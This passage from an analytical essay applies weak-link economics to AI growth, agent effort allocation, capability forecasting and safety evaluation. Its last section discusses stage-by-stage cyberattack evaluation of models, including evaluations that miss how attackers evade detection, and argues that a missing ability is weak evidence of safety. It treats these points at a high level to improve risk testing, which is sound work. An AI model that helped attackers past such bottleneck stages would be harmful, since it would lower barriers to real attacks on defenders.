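In the first case, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above the old trend. In the second, income becomes infinite in the model around 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Weak links delay this explosive growth, but they prevent it only if some of them are permanent.

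Some historical evidence supports this account. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87 percent of later productivity growth in private business would have disappeared. Growth came mostly from moving work out of the slow component into the fast one. But the estimate relies on ChatGPT's classification of which tasks firms had automated in each decade. If automation had been half as fast as that classification implies, the lower bound on the machines' advantage would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

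### Do past elasticities still apply?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, accepts the model as an account of the past but doubts that its parameters will still hold with AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves all tasks in fixed proportions, whereas real firms have strong reasons to aim research at the bottlenecks. In the opening example, if research aimed this way had made both components grow by 28 percent a year, instead of one by 50 percent and the other by 10, the minimum would have reached 3.50. Coey also suggests adding to the model digital workers, whose number can grow with investment, and tasks that people and machines do together, so that better machines also make people more productive at the bottlenecks.

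The blogger Bayesian Investor argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. On this view, the real dispute is about how soon machines can do every task that growth requires. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around 2030 and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti have a good answer to the claim that past elasticities will not apply once work is reorganised. They define tasks broadly, so "till the soil" is the same task whether a farmer uses an ox or a satellite-guided tractor. Their model treats a new way of working as a new procedure that makes a task cheaper, and the historical data already include many such changes. Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour lie between 0.3 and 0.7, and they include the effect of firms moving tasks from people to machines. The elasticity between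 the tasks themselves should therefore be even lower.

They also point to computing power, which has become vastly cheaper since 2000, while firms have reorganised much of their work around it. Computing's share of income fell from about 4.3 to 3.0 percent over that time. It should have risen if cheap computing could easily replace other inputs.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* (Gans, 2026) partly supports both sides. When technology changes smoothly, redrawing the boundaries between jobs saves little. But firms can reorganise abruptly when interfaces are standardised or when the number of jobs they split the work into changes, and data from smoother periods would not predict this.

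Bayesian Investor is right that speed is the main disagreement, since explosive growth also happens in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines can do everything. But the elasticity of substitution matters more as automation approaches that point. If nothing else changes, raising the share of the economy with infinite productivity from 90 to 99 percent multiplies output by 10 at an elasticity of 0.5, but by only 2.7 at 0.3. The elasticity would still matter if the last weak link were something other than labour, and Bayesian Investor expects energy to be a weak link.

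Historical data is a reasonable guide to how much a remaining bottleneck will slow growth. But the data covers computers that still needed people to decide what to compute, so it is a poor guide to how long each bottleneck will remain.

### An agent that moves effort to its weakest step

Like Gans and Goldfarb's worker, an agent with a fixed computing budget can use the computation a better tool saves on one step for the other steps. Suppose a task needs equal amounts of work from both components in the opening example. If results are proportional to effort, shifting effort toward the slow component can raise the whole from the minimum of the two to their harmonic mean, as in Jones's economy. After five years, an agent that puts 83 percent of its effort into the slow component reaches 2.66, compared with 1.61 if it splits its effort evenly.

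Moving effort from the fast component to the slow one raises the level of the whole but not its long-run growth rate. With two components, it can at most double the minimum. After ten years, the slow component takes 96 percent of the effort, and the whole grows at little more than 10 percent a year.

Some of the economics does not apply to AI agents, because a worker's day has a fixed length, while a developer can buy an agent more computation. But extra computation doesn't help with a step that fails the same way every time, or with one whose failures the agent cannot detect.

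The case for long unchecked chains also weakens, because it depends on checks taking a lot of work. Suppose a chain has 100 steps, each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, and checks are perfect. An agent that checks only the final result, and restarts whenever it is wrong, runs an average of 273 steps and 2.7 checks. An agent that checks every step and repeats the failed ones averages 101 steps and 101 checks. Checking every step takes less total work as long as a check takes less than about 1.75 times as much work as a step. Automatic tests often meet this condition, but a person reading a report rarely does.

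A forecaster also can't apply the elasticity of 0.3 to an agent, because it describes tasks across an economy and may not describe any single firm. In Demirer and colleagues' model, every firm needs its inputs in fixed proportions, yet the economy as a whole can substitute one input for another because which firms find AI worthwhile depends on its cost. An average over many agents could likewise fail to describe any one of them.

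### Forecasts from the model alone

Forecasters often extend the trend in a language model's own scores to the systems built on it. The resulting forecast can be too high or too low, depending on the composition rule. Suppose the model is the fast component in the opening example and its tools are the slow one. Under the weakest-link rule, the forecast is 7.59 but the system reaches only 1.61, so the forecast is too high by a factor of 4.7. If the model is instead the slow component and the system can use whichever component is better, the forecast is 1.61 but the system reaches 7.59, so the forecast is too low by the same factor.

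Extrapolating from the whole system's trend is safer, but that trend can break when a different component becomes the limit. If the fast component starts at 0.2 and the slow one at 1, the minimum grows by 50 percent a year for just over five years, then by 10 percent. The first five years of data would show no sign of the slowdown. Under the best-member rule, the same components produce 10 percent growth for just over five years and 50 percent afterwards. Combined capability could also improve suddenly if developers redesign a system once a component passes some threshold, as firms do in Demirer and colleagues' model.

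A forecaster can look for such breaks by replacing one component with a near-perfect version and testing the system. For example, if perfect search results would barely improve a research assistant, further progress in search will barely improve it either.

### When a missing ability is not a safeguard

People often argue that an AI system is safe because it cannot do one of the necessary stages of a dangerous project. This applies the weakest-link rule to harm. The argument holds only if the user cannot get the missing ability elsewhere, such as from a specialist or another model, and cannot choose a route that avoids that stage.

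Suppose a project needs two stages, and a model succeeds at the first 90 percent of the time and never at the second. The model alone never completes the project. If its users can get the second stage done elsewhere 70 percent of the time, they complete the project 63 percent of the time. A test of the model alone would give the same result whether or not that outside help existed.

*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, by Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers how difficult each stage of a cyberattack is for attackers, as well as whether a model can complete it. The researchers examined more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real attacks and chose seven typical kinds of attack. They then used incident records and experts' estimates to find the bottlenecks, the stages that take attackers the most time, effort or skill. They argue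 that these bottlenecks have limited complex attacks to groups with large resources, and that the main risk from advanced AI is that it will make those stages much less demanding.

The total saving depends more on which stages become cheaper than on how many do. If three stages cost 80, 15 and 5, making the two cheaper ones free saves 20 percent, while halving the cost of the most expensive one saves 40 percent. A model that does well on only one test in a set could therefore add more risk than a model that does well on most of them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, likewise recommends that companies identify the stages where AI help would be necessary or a significant advantage.

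Tests can also leave out important stages of an attack. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025), in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI*, found that existing evaluations often overlooked how attackers avoid detection and keep their access, although AI could be particularly effective there. They also judged that 2025 models were unlikely, in isolation, to give attackers breakthrough capabilities, but attackers can combine a model with other tools and their own skills.

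Weak links can also make the target of an attack more vulnerable. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that they slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, because damage to one link can do great harm. In the opening example, using the harmonic mean, halving the fast component after five years lowers the whole by 15 percent, while halving the slow one lowers it by 45 percent. A defender has to protect every link because an attacker can choose which one to damage.

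A missing ability can still be good evidence of safety if every route to the harm needs it and users can't get it from another source. Both conditions can change while the model stays the same, for example when another company releases a better tool. Developers who rely on this argument should therefore test the model together with the best components its users could obtain, and repeat the test when better ones appear.
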